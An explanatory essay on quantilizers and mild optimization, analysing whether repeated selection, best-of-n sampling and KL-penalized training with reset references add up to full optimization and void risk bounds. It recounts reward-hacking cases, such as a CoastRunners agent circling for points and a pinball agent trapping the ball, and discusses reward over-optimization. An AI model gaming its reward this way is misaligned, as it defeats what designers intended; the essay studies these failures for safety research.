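# Does Repeated or Composed Mild Optimization Collapse into Full Optimization?

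## Mild optimization, its guarantee, and the ways it can be repeated

Mild optimization means designing artificial agents to choose options that are better than usual without seeking the best one available. Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it an imperfect score, called a proxy utility, as a stand-in. An agent that searches hard for the highest score tends to find options where the score no longer matches what people want. The best-known mild optimizer is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the actions that some trusted source, such as a person, might have taken. A short proof gives an upper limit on the extra harm one such pick can cause.

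The proof covers only one choice, but agents act many times, and developers often train a new version of a system on the best outputs of the previous one. People disagree about whether these mild steps add up to full optimization, with the dangers that mildness was meant to avoid. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "repetition" and "collapse."

### Why maximizing a proxy goes wrong

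*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases in which an agent scores highly on the reward it is given but does poorly at what its designer wanted. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled repeatedly through the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated walkers that evolved under a reward for speed grew large legs and fell over. Carey's own agents behaved similarly. One was rewarded for leaning forward at the ankle and leaned until it fell over. Another, playing video pinball, trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce for points indefinitely. In all of these cases, the search succeeded in finding behavior with a very high score, but the score was wrong for that behavior.

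An imperfect score becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A weak agent with that goal makes ordinary trades, but a strong one considers millions of strategies, including some that no trader would think of, and the top-ranked strategy may well rank first because of a harm that the score leaves out. Designers can patch the score each time they notice such a harm, but the list of harms has no obvious end. Taylor's proposal leaves the score imperfect and limits how hard the agent optimizes it.

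### The quantilizer and its proof

A quantilizer uses a base distribution *p*, which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action, and a fraction *q*. It ranks the actions by expected proxy utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total base probability reaches *q*. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability needed to reach *q* counts. The quantilizer then draws one of these actions at random, with their probabilities divided by *q* so that they sum to one. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth by probability, not by number of actions, so a thousand outlandish schemes with a combined base probability of one in a billion take up almost none of that tenth. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches an ordinary maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution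 might produce.

Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. The scaling step never multiplies a probability by more than 1/*q*, so for every action

$$Q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q},$$

and for any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The first line limits the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the agent than under the base distribution. The second line multiplies by the cost and sums over actions, which shows that the agent's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The agent never computes *c*, and nobody has to know what it is. It could be money, injuries, or the chance that the action ends in disaster. The proof uses the proxy utility only to sort the actions, so a quantilizer has the same limit whether its proxy utility is good or worthless.

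Suppose that a person doing some job would cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would then cause one with probability at most ten in a million, or one in 100,000. The risk is that high only if every catastrophic action is in the top tenth of the ranking. If the catastrophic actions are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at one in a million. The upper bound rises to one in 10,000 at *q* = 0.01, and to 1 at *q* = 0.000001, where it no longer gives any protection.

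### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on risk is relative to the base distribution. If the people whose actions that distribution describes sometimes take reckless actions, the quantilizer may take them up to 1/*q* times as often. A base risk as low as one in a million is also hard to verify. A record of a thousand human decisions without a catastrophe is statistically compatible with a risk of about three in a thousand per decision, which a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could raise to about 3%.

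The other assumption is that the cost has a modest average under the base distribution and is never negative. Carey splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent has, and a hidden part, and assumes that the base distribution loses at most *k* on average from the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* from it. If some actions carry a hidden benefit of up to *b*, the possible loss grows to *k*/*q* + *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*, because benefits can offset harms in the average. Suppose nine actions out of ten bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth brings a hidden harm of 9. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 whose score favours the tenth action loses 9 every time.

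Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no limit, plain imitation has a guarantee but no quantilizer with *q* below 1 does. But if hidden harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximization. So quantilization suits only cases where an action may be far worse than it looks but not far better.

For that kind of ignorance, Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal. In Carey's restatement of the argument, an adversary chooses the hidden cost and puts all of it on the action whose probability the strategy has raised most, relative to the base distribution. The average cost can then be *k* under the base distribution, but under the strategy it is *k* times the largest density ratio. A strategy's worst case therefore depends only on that ratio. If the ratio is capped at 1/*q*, the way to get the most proxy utility is to give the top action as much probability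 as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

If a strategy puts any weight on an action the base distribution never takes, its expected cost has no upper limit, because the adversary can assign unlimited cost to that action without changing the base distribution's average cost. Carey points out that some reasonable-looking compromises have this problem. For example, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour still settles on one action, and where actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero.

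The practical results are mixed. Carey built three game environments with misleading rewards (a car in a valley, a one-legged hopper and a pinball table) and trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, out of 901, 3,835 and 380 respectively. Measured by the true reward, the quantilizers beat agents that maximized the misleading one in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was clearly better at the hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offers a guarantee only for pinball, so it does not explain the improvement over imitation at the hopper. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems do not cover. The learner has only samples from the base distribution, and its neural network only approximates the top slice. Either error can compound once a system starts to learn from its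 own selections.

### The cross-entropy method

The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a natural way to build a quantilizer. Train a generative model on text that people have written, prompt it with the task, sample many outputs and return the best. Sampling and keeping the best is also the first half of a well-known optimization algorithm, the cross-entropy method. It grew out of work by Reuven Rubinstein in 1997 on estimating the probability of rare events in networks, and within a few years Rubinstein had turned it to hard search problems. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, derive it in full, and Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *Online Variants of the Cross-Entropy Method*, give a compact version that runs roughly as follows:

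1. Start with a distribution over options that has adjustable parameters.
2. Draw *N* options from it and score each one.
3. Keep the top-scoring fraction of the batch, the elite.
4. Find the parameters under which the elite would have been most probable, and move the current parameters part or all of the way towards them.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the elite's threshold score no longer rises or the distribution has shrunk to a single option.

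If the procedure stops after step 3 and picks one member of the elite at random, it performs quantilization by sampling, with the elite fraction as *q*. The chance of picking any action *a* is at most *p*(*a*)/*q*, even for small batches. In a batch of *N* actions, *a* appears *N* × *p*(*a*) times on average, so it appears in the elite at most that often on average. The elite has at least *qN* members, each equally likely to be picked, so the chance of picking *a* is at most *Np*(*a*)/(*qN*), which equals *p*(*a*)/*q*.

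Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, while the cross-entropy method ranks samples by the score they happened to get. In *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show that when scores are noisy, the method does not optimize expected value. Suppose half the batch is option A, which always scores 5, and half is option B, which scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. B averages only 2, yet the best tenth of a large batch consists entirely of B. The 1/*q* limit still holds, because it doesn't depend on the ranking being right, but the maximum that a repeated process moves toward may not be the option with the best average.

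The method differs from quantilization in step 4, the refit. De Boer and colleagues illustrate the method with a hidden string of ten bits, five ones and then five zeros. A guess scores one point for each matching bit. Each bit starts with an equal chance of being 0 or 1, each batch has 50 guesses, and the elite fraction is 0.1. The threshold score rose from 7 to 9 to 10, and after three rounds the distribution produced the hidden string every time.

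The first of those rounds is enough to break the limit. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 176 match the hidden string in seven or more places. A quantilizer that chose evenly among those 176 would make the hidden string about 5.8 times likelier than it was at the start, and an exact refit, in which the new base distribution equals the selected one, would keep that figure at 5.8. The refit used here raises it further because it records only how often each position holds a one and treats the positions as independent. With a very large batch, each position comes out right with probability 0.739, and all ten together with probability 0.739 to the tenth power, or 0.048, which is about 50 times the starting probability.

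When the aim is to estimate a rare probability, the tutorial's algorithm weights each elite sample by the ratio of its probability under the starting distribution to its probability under the current one, and so keeps track of where it started. The optimization version drops this weight because the starting distribution is a fairly arbitrary choice there. This matters for safety because a quantilizer's guarantee is stated entirely relative to its starting distribution.

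### Ways of repeating a mild step

An agent can make many decisions with the same *q* and base distribution, as a trading program would if it quantilized every order. Each order obeys the limit, but the limit on the whole sequence is looser because density ratios multiply. After two independent decisions at *q* = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can be up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. After ten decisions, a particular sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI warns in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. How much the multiplication matters depends on whether harm comes from single actions, so that the harms add, or from combinations of actions.

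Refitting changes the base distribution. The cross-entropy method does this deliberately, and with exact refits the kept fractions multiply, so three rounds that each keep 0.1 leave a thousandth of the original probability. A comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a version for generative models. After its initial training, the model trains on its own outputs, the rewards in that data drift upwards, and the target quantile rises with them. The commenter guessed that one could ask only for the work of a pretty good biologist and let the model's standard for "pretty good" rise over time, without ever requesting something far outside its current range. A reply guessed that a continuous path might just as well lead from the median human to a very dangerous model.

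In a stack, the output of one round becomes the evaluator for the next. For example, a quantilizer might choose the design of a reward model, which would then rank the candidates for a later choice. A similar, old objection to mild agents is that a satisficer, an agent content with any action above some threshold, might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to clear the threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. If people would do it once in a million occasions, a single quantilization at *q* = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000.

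That answer is less reassuring for a stack, where handing over the judgement is routine. But the limit on the last round's actions holds whichever evaluator ranks them, as long as that round draws them from the original base distribution. The limit needs a new argument if earlier outputs also affect the distribution that later rounds draw from, or if an evaluator can itself cause harm.

### What collapse can mean

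In its weakest sense, "collapse" means that the guarantee is lost, as the upper bound on the risk of harm rises until it rules nothing out. If the base risk is one in a million, this happens once the density ratio reaches a million, which takes six tenfold increases. Losing the guarantee only changes what can be proved, and the actual risk may still be tiny.

Loss of randomness means that the distribution shrinks to a single option. De Boer and colleagues saw this in many applications of the cross-entropy method, and Szita and Lőrincz review a proof that, for strings of bits, the basic algorithm ends this way with probability 1. The surviving option is not necessarily the best one, nor is it necessarily dangerous. If people would have chosen it half the time anyway, its density ratio is 2 and the guarantee is still useful, but if they would have chosen it one time in a billion, the ratio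 is a billion.

A mild optimizer reaches the maximum when its distribution concentrates on the options with the highest proxy utility, and only this makes it behave like the maximizer it was supposed to replace. Its choice can still be random at that point if many options tie for the top score. The guarantee can also be lost long before the optimizer reaches the maximum. Six exact rounds at *q* = 0.1 leave a millionth of the original probability, which is enough to void a ceiling that started at one in a million. In a space of long texts or plans, that millionth may still contain an enormous number of options, most of them well short of the best.

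## The view that repetition adds up to full optimization

The view that mild steps add up to full optimization rests on an identity. Suppose a designer runs a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, refits the base distribution to its choices, and does this six times. If every refit is exact and the ranking stays the same, the result is the same agent as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.000001. A designer who would never run that quantilizer might be happy to run the six milder steps. The identity takes only a few lines to prove, and similar ones hold for methods that developers use to train language models.

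### Why the kept fractions multiply

Lay the actions along a line of length 1, best first, and give each a length equal to its base probability. A quantilizer keeps the stretch from 0 to *q* and enlarges it 1/*q* times, so that it fills the whole line again. After an exact refit, the next round starts from this enlarged line, with the surviving actions in the same order. The first *q* of the enlarged line is the stretch from 0 to *q*² on the original line, and one more round leaves the stretch from 0 to *q*³. If a cut falls in the middle of an action, the action keeps the part of its length before the cut, as in a single quantilization. Let *T*ₖ(*a*) be the part of *p*(*a*) that lies within the top *q*ᵏ of the original base distribution. After *k* rounds the agent takes action *a* with probability

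$$Q_k(a) = \frac{T_k(a)}{q^k} \;\le\; \frac{p(a)}{q^k}.$$

This is the formula for one quantilization with fraction *q*ᵏ. The density ratio therefore reaches 1/*q*ᵏ for every action that lies wholly inside the top slice. The same holds when the fractions differ between rounds, so rounds at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, in any order, are equivalent to a single quantilization at 0.01. Because the final distribution is the same either way, a designer with a reason to reject the single severe step has the same reason to reject the series of mild ones.

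A milder step delays the loss of the guarantee but does not prevent it. If the bound on the risk starts at one in a million, six rounds at *q* = 0.1 raise it to 100%, where it no longer guarantees anything. At *q* = 0.5 the bound is 52% after 19 rounds and passes 100% on the twentieth. Even at *q* = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth each time, it passes 100% after 132 rounds.

The agent becomes a maximizer somewhat later. Suppose that the best-scoring action has a base probability of 10⁻⁹ and that *q* = 0.1. After six rounds the agent takes that action one time in a thousand, after eight rounds one time in ten, and after nine rounds every time. So the guarantee is already empty three rounds before the agent becomes a maximizer. An observer could easily miss the change, because over the first six rounds the scores improve steadily and the agent hardly ever takes the action it will soon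 take every time.

### Counting selection in bits

The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and it is convenient to measure selection in bits. One quantilization applies log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection, which is 1 bit at *q* = 0.5 and about 3.3 bits at *q* = 0.1. After *k* rounds the total is *k* × log₂(1/*q*). If the base risk is one in a million, the bound on the risk exceeds 1, and so gives no information, once the total passes about 19.9 bits, however the designer divides those bits between rounds.

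| Fraction kept (*q*) | Bits per round | Rounds until a one-in-a-million base risk leaves no guarantee | Rounds until a best action with base probability 10⁻⁹ takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 132 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 3 | 5 |

These bits can also be understood as the length of a message. Suppose a perfect optimizer can only name one entry on a public list of 2ⁿ actions drawn at random from the base distribution. Naming an entry takes *n* bits, and if the optimizer names the best one, it does about as well as a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ. One round at *q* = 0.5 is thus roughly as strong as an optimizer that can send one bit, and twenty exact rounds are roughly as strong as one that can send twenty bits, enough to pick one entry from a list of about a million.

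### Best-of-*n* sampling

Language-model developers rarely describe their methods as quantilization, but they often use a close relative called best-of-*n* sampling. They draw *n* responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people would prefer), and return the one with the highest score. Because they select one response out of *n*, the density ratio is at most *n*, as it is for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

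Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, observe that best-of-*n* applied to the outputs of best-of-*n* is the same as best-of-*n*². A knockout tournament works this way. If two responses meet in each match and the winners of two matches then meet, the final winner is the best of four. With *k* layers of matches between *n* responses each, the winner is the best of *n*ᵏ. In symbols, if a fraction *F* of the base responses score no higher than some level, the best of *n* stays at or below that level with probability *F*ⁿ, and *k* exact rounds turn this into

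$$F^{\,n^k}.$$

Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024, and about 64% of the resulting responses come from the top thousandth of the original distribution. Twenty rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, which caps the density ratio at just over a million, the same cap as twenty quantilizations at *q* = 0.5.

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their method on this effect rather than treating it as a hazard. The method trains a model to produce in a single draw what best-of-*n* would have selected, then uses the trained model as the starting point for the next round. A large *n* in one round would require too much sampling and magnify errors in the estimated ranks, while repeating *n* = 2 enough times reaches the same result with less sampling. They also warn that too large an *n* eventually over-optimizes the reward. The choice of *n* limits how far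 the model can move from its starting point in a single round, but with repeated rounds nobody has to choose that distance in advance, so it depends on when the developer stops.

Their experiments follow the law fairly closely. On a news summarization task, models that learned from a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped gaining reward, and they stopped sooner when *n* was smaller. Models that repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4, with a new starting point every 1,000 training steps, kept gaining. Reaching a given reward through repeated rounds moved a model about as far from the original as reaching it in a single round.

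The team measured that distance as KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the trained model's own responses. In a further run with Gemma 7B, an open Google model, KL divergence rose steadily and roughly linearly under a variant with *n* = 2 and a gradually moving starting point. Adding a constant number of bits per round would produce about that pattern. Google used this variant to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

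*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round can make a model only as good as best-of-*n* sampling from the model it started from. A developer who wants more from the same method must therefore either raise *n* or run another round.

### KL penalties with a moving reference

Another common way to keep a model near its starting point is to charge it for moving. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn a high reward *R* minus a penalty, which is a coefficient *β* times the KL divergence from a reference model. A large *β* holds the model close to the reference. The best possible solution multiplies the reference probability π₀(*y*) of each response *y* by an exponential of its reward:

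$$\pi_1(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If the developers now make this solution the new reference and train again with the same reward and the same *β*, they multiply by the same exponential a second time. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carry this through to *k* rounds:

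$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}.$$

So *k* rounds at full penalty have the same solution as one round with the penalty cut to *β*/*k*. If one response scores one unit higher than another and *β* = 1, each round multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7, and ten rounds by about 22,000. As *k* grows, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward.

Repeated KL-penalized optimization can approach the maximum much more slowly than repeated best-of-*n*. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-*n* solves a KL-penalized problem in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of the fraction of reference responses that a response beats, and *β* is 1/(*n* − 1). If that reward keeps referring to the original model, ten rounds with the penalty for *n* = 2 lead only to best-of-11. Ten rounds of best-of-2 lead to best-of-1,024, because each round ranks responses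 against those of the already improved model. Both processes approach the maximum, but the one with a fixed reward may take a long time if that reward barely distinguishes the best responses from merely good ones.

Developers do reset the reference in practice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a method that periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training. With a fixed reference, the accumulated divergence eventually dominates the objective, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. For someone who relies on the penalty for safety, the stall means the penalty is working as intended, and the reset removes the limit just as it takes effect.

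Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on a small model that summarizes Reddit posts. They trained it on one reward model, the proxy, and used a stronger one to stand in for people's real judgement. One run used *β* = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, and the other used *β* = 0.06 and never reset it. By the formula, the two runs should reach about the same proxy reward after five resets, and they roughly did. But the run with resets scored considerably higher on the stronger reward model.

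The team also tried a fixed reference with a penalty that shrank on a schedule, so that both procedures had the same theoretical solution at every stage. This beat a constant penalty but still did worse than the repeated resets. Their explanation is that each period of training after a reset settles into a region where small changes to the model matter less and the proxy is more accurate. The formula thus predicted fairly well how strongly the model would optimize the proxy, but not how much of that optimization would be harmful.

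### A convergence theorem for exact refits

The cross-entropy method is one of the estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which sample, select and refit. Zhang and Mühlenbein (2004), in *On the Convergence of a Class of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, prove that such an algorithm converges to the global optimum if the distribution of its new samples exactly matches that of the selected ones. The result holds for three widely used selection methods.

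This view fits the laws above. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Krejca and Witt, 2018) reviews convergence studies of truncation, tournament and fitness-proportionate selection, each of which has a counterpart among the mild steps. Truncation keeps the top fraction, as a quantilizer does. A tournament between two samples is best-of-2. Fitness-proportionate selection multiplies each option's probability by its score, so *k* rounds multiply it by the *k*th power of the score. A KL penalty with *β* = 1 and a reference that resets to the previous round's output does the same if the reward is the logarithm of the score.

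The theorem matters here because a distribution can shrink to a single option that isn't any good. Exact refitting prevents this, provided the best option had some probability at the start. It also converges quickly. *Adapted maximum-likelihood Gaussian models for numerical optimization with continuous EDAs* (Bosman, Grahl and Thierens, 2007) describes a search that starts with equal probability everywhere. If the probability after every selection is still uniform over all the options at least as good as the worst survivor, the search approaches the optimum exponentially fast, which is the *q*ᵏ law again.

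Repeated selection can still reach the global optimum when the new model doesn't reproduce every detail of the selected distribution. *On the convergence of a factorized distribution algorithm with truncation selection* (Zhang, 2004) covers scores that are sums of parts, where each part depends on only some of the variables. For a class of such scores, repeatedly keeping the top fraction of each batch and fitting a simplified model to it converges to the global optimum, provided the model represents the right dependencies between variables. This result also assumes batches of unlimited size.

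### Rankings that change between rounds

The *q*ᵏ law assumes one fixed ranking, but a chain of mild optimizers may well use a different one at each link. The 1/*q* limit on each round holds for any ranking, so rounds with fractions *q*₁ to *q*ₖ still cap the density ratio at

$$\frac{1}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k}.$$

Using a different criterion at each step changes where the process ends up. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 equally likely flats. It first keeps the ten with the shortest commute, then picks the cheapest of those. The chosen flat has a density ratio of 100, the maximum for 100 equally likely options. Yet nine flats may be closer to work and dozens may be cheaper. If the agent applied the criteria in the opposite order, it would pick the closest of the ten cheapest flats, which will often be a different one.

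Opposed rankings make the gap as wide as possible. Suppose odd rounds keep the better half of the current distribution and even rounds keep the worse half. The first round leaves the top half of the original distribution, the second leaves the second-best quarter, and further rounds close in on the point one third of the way down from the best. After twenty rounds, the density ratio is about a million and a one-in-a-million guarantee no longer holds, yet about a third of the original distribution is better than the action the agent takes. A high density ratio therefore shows that a process was selective, but not that it selected for anything in particular.

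Repeated KL-penalized training is simpler because the exponents add. If training alternates between two reward models with equal penalties, and the reference is reset to the current model each time, the model converges on the response with the highest total reward, which may be only second best under each reward model. The result is the same whichever reward model is used first.

This is only partly reassuring for safety. An agent that maximizes neither utility is not the maximizer that mild optimization was meant to avoid. But the guarantee weakens as fast as before, and a catastrophic action can now end up with all the probability without coming first in any ranking, as long as it survives each cut.

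### Demski's recursive quantilizers

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), by Abram Demski of MIRI, describes and then criticizes the recursive quantilizer, in which rankings change by design. It selects among question-answering systems, which can answer ordinary questions and can also propose a value function for judging other systems or a safe distribution from which to select them. People supply the first value function and the first safe distribution, and quantilizing with these yields a distribution over systems. The next stage draws two systems from it independently, asks one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes again. This continues until another stage would add nothing. Demski hoped that later systems would interpret human feedback more wisely than the crude initial value function.

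Demski raises the objection that quantilizers bound risk, but "iteration increases risk arbitrarily." One stage can raise a catastrophe risk from *c* to *c*/*q*, and its output then serves as the safe distribution for the next stage. If that distribution is as risky as the stage that produced it, the next stage starts from *c*/*q* instead of *c*, so the bound after *k* stages is *c*/*q*ᵏ, and in the limit there is no bound. Demski calls this the naive reading and sketches a possible escape, in which later stages get so much better at spotting catastrophes that the risks add up to a small total.

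In one respect the design is weaker than repeated quantilization with exact refits, which caps the density ratio relative to the human starting distribution at 1/*q*ᵏ. In this design, a system may propose any safe distribution, and if that distribution contains systems the starting distribution would never have produced, the ratio has no cap.

Demski also worries about the randomness in each draw. A badly chosen value function leads the next selection to pick a bad system, which then supplies a poor value function or safe distribution to later selections. Each quantilization depends on two earlier ones, so their number roughly doubles with every level. Suppose that each has the same independent one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, and that nothing downstream corrects a mistake. A tree 17 levels deep contains 131,071 quantilizations, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 73%.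 The risk to the final result would be lower if later stages repaired errors. Demski allows that this might happen from a good enough starting point, within a "basin of attraction", but doubts that a distribution could reliably start there.

A further objection applies to the first stage, before any repetition. Systems that fit the human feedback and share human values are a narrow target, so *q* has to be small enough to hit it. For each such system there may be many others that are just as coherent but have different values. If these dangerous systems make up more of the safe distribution than the target does, *c* is greater than *q* and the bound guarantees nothing. For instance, if the target is one system in 10¹² and the dangerous systems are one in 10¹⁰, *c*/*q* is 100. The dangerous systems fit the feedback less well, so a good value function would rank most of them low and the actual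 risk could be small. But a quantilizer was supposed to be safe even with a bad ranking, and here its safety would depend on a good one. Demski judges that the dangerous systems outnumber the target, but supports this in the post with an intuitive argument and no measurement.

### Limits of the case

All of these arguments concern what designers can guarantee. Under exact refitting with a fixed ranking, the actual risk after *k* rounds equals the share of the original top *q*ᵏ that is catastrophic. With a base risk of one in a million and six rounds at *q* = 0.1, that share can be anything from 0 to 100%. If every catastrophic action scores below the median, the first round removes them all. If a tenth of their total probability lies in the top millionth, the risk after six rounds is 10%. To conclude from the lost guarantee that the danger is real, one must also assume that catastrophic actions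 are concentrated at the very top of the ranking. The boat that circled for points and the walkers that fell over are reasons to take this assumption seriously, but whether it holds depends on the particular score and task, and it does not follow from the *q*ᵏ law.

Exact refitting also never adds actions to the original support, the set of actions to which the base distribution gives some probability. An action that starts at zero probability stays there through any number of rounds, so the process ends at the best action the trusted source might have taken, which may be much worse than the best possible action. This excludes little for a language model, which gives almost every text some tiny probability. Rare actions still take many rounds to become likely, however. After nine rounds at *q* = 0.1, an action with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁵ has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being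 chosen, and an elaborate plan with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would need 300 rounds to become certain.

Finally, no refit is exact in practice. Krejca and Witt note that the 2004 convergence proofs assume an infinite population, and that with finite batches, chance can fix a model on an inferior option. Bosman and colleagues note that the exact distribution of the selected options can be arbitrarily complex, so any working algorithm has to approximate it. The approximation may stop the process early, but it may also speed it up, as the refit did in the ten-bit example. An approximate model can also give probability to options outside the original support, and for those options 1/*q*ᵏ is not an upper limit even after one round.

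## The view that repeated selection settles early, often short of the best option

With exact refits, repeated selection ends at the option with the highest proxy utility. Working algorithms instead refit from a limited batch of samples, usually to a simple family of distributions. Researchers who study the cross-entropy method under those conditions have found that the distribution still shrinks to a single option, sometimes within a dozen rounds, but that this option may be well short of the best. That could help mild optimization, since a process that stops early never becomes a maximizer, though how much it helps depends on where the process stops and what engineers do when they notice.

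### A theorem about settling

Andre Costa, Owen Jones and Dirk Kroese proved the main result in 2007. Szita and Lőrincz review it and extend it to versions of the method that update after every sample. The options are strings of *n* bits. For each position, the model stores the probability of a one, which starts strictly between 0 and 1. Each round moves every probability a fixed fraction *α* of the way towards the share of ones among the elite. The theorem has two parts:

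- With probability 1, every position's probability converges to 0 or 1, so the model ends up producing a single string.
- The process generates the best string at least once along the way with a probability that approaches 1 as *α* approaches zero.

The second part concerns whether the best string ever appears, which is a weaker result than the process settling on it. Szita and Lőrincz call the two statements "rather weak" and describe the process as a "trapped random walk", in which each probability moves up and down until it gets stuck at 0 or 1.

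Repeated selection gets stuck because it can only choose among the strings in the batch. If every string in a batch has a one in the third position, so does every member of the elite, even if a zero there would score higher. The refit then raises the probability of a one, which makes another such batch more likely. Suppose the probability is 0.9, each batch has ten strings, and *α* is 0.5. Successive batches with only ones in that position raise the probability to 0.95, 0.975 and so on, and the chance that every batch is like this is (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …)¹⁰, or about 13%. The position therefore locks on a one at least that often, however much better a zero would score.

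The general proof uses the same idea. After any upward move, the probability is at least some fixed positive amount, because at least one elite string had a one in that position. From there, the chance that it never moves down again also has a fixed positive minimum, and the same is true in the other direction. Changing direction infinitely often would mean reversing every time despite this chance, which has probability zero, so the probability eventually moves in one direction only. It can't settle between zero and one, because a batch of all ones or all zeros would eventually move it by a sizeable amount.

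For the second part, Szita and Lőrincz take the worst case, in which every update moves away from the best string. Let *α*₁ be the step for a single elite sample, which is *α* divided by the number of elite samples in a batch. One update multiplies the probability of the correct bit at a position by no less than 1 − *α*₁. If the best string starts with probability *φ*₁, its probability at sample *t* is therefore at least *φ*₁(1 − *α*₁)ⁿᵗ. Adding up these chances gives

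$$P(\text{best string never appears}) \;\le\; e^{-\varphi_1 h}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{1-(1-\alpha_1)^n} - 1.$$

As the step shrinks, *h* grows without limit and the bound falls to zero. (The paper prints that *h* goes to zero, which is a slip.)

For ten bits that are each equally likely to start as 0 or 1, *φ*₁ is 1/1,024. The upper bound on the probability of missing the best string is then about 0.91 at a step of 10⁻³, 0.38 at 10⁻⁴, and 0.00006 at 10⁻⁵. For twenty bits, lowering the bound to 0.00006 takes a step of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

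These figures are so poor because the bound doesn't depend on the score. *h* is roughly the number of random draws from the starting distribution, so the step of 10⁻⁵ amounts to drawing about 10,000 strings at random from a space of 1,024. With an informative score, the method can do far better, as in the tutorial example where it found a hidden ten-bit string in three rounds. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that the method usually misses the best option. It does show that with a constant step the method always loses its randomness and isn't guaranteed to end on a good option.

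### Drift when the score is uninformative

A position can lock even when the score doesn't depend on it. Suppose all strings score the same, so an elite of ten is a random sample, and each refit sets a position's probability of a one, *p*, to the elite's share of ones there. The new value equals the old one on average but varies randomly around it. The product *p*(1 − *p*) measures how far a position is from locking, and on average it falls by a tenth each round. For positions that start at *p* = 0.5, the average product falls from 0.25 to 0.0013 after 50 rounds, so nearly every position has locked. With an elite of 1,000, the same fall takes about 100 times as many rounds.

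Krejca (2019), in *Theoretical Analyses of Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, studies this effect in a broad class of algorithms that treat bits independently. Even when all options look equally good and the updates leave the model unchanged on average, the model quickly comes to favour some options strongly over others with no evidence.

If twenty bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, drift until all are fixed, the surviving string has a density ratio of about a million relative to the base distribution, enough to void a one-in-a-million guarantee. But drift is undirected, so averaged over all possible runs, each string survives with its starting probability. If one string in a million is catastrophic, drift has a one-in-a-million chance of settling on it, after which the model produces it every time. The expected number of catastrophes is the same as under the base distribution,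 but they are concentrated in the rare runs that settle on the catastrophic string.

### Selecting repeatedly from one batch

The simplest process that settles early never receives new options. Suppose a designer draws 1,000 options from the base distribution, keeps the top 100, copies each ten times to refill the batch, and repeats. After one round 100 distinct options remain, after two rounds ten, and after three rounds only the best of the original 1,000, so further rounds change nothing. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, likewise use a mathematical model of selection in which an option's share of the population stays at zero once it reaches zero.

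This gives a guarantee that holds for any number of rounds. An option can win only if it was in the original batch, and the chance that a particular option appears among *N* draws is at most *N* times its base probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds *N*, regardless of the ranking or the fraction kept in each round. With a batch of 1,000 and a base risk of one in a million, the final risk is at most one in 1,000. Three rounds at *q* = 0.1 reduce this batch to one option, so a fourth changes nothing. Under exact refits, three rounds would also multiply the risk by up to 1,000, but a fourth would raise that limit to 10,000.

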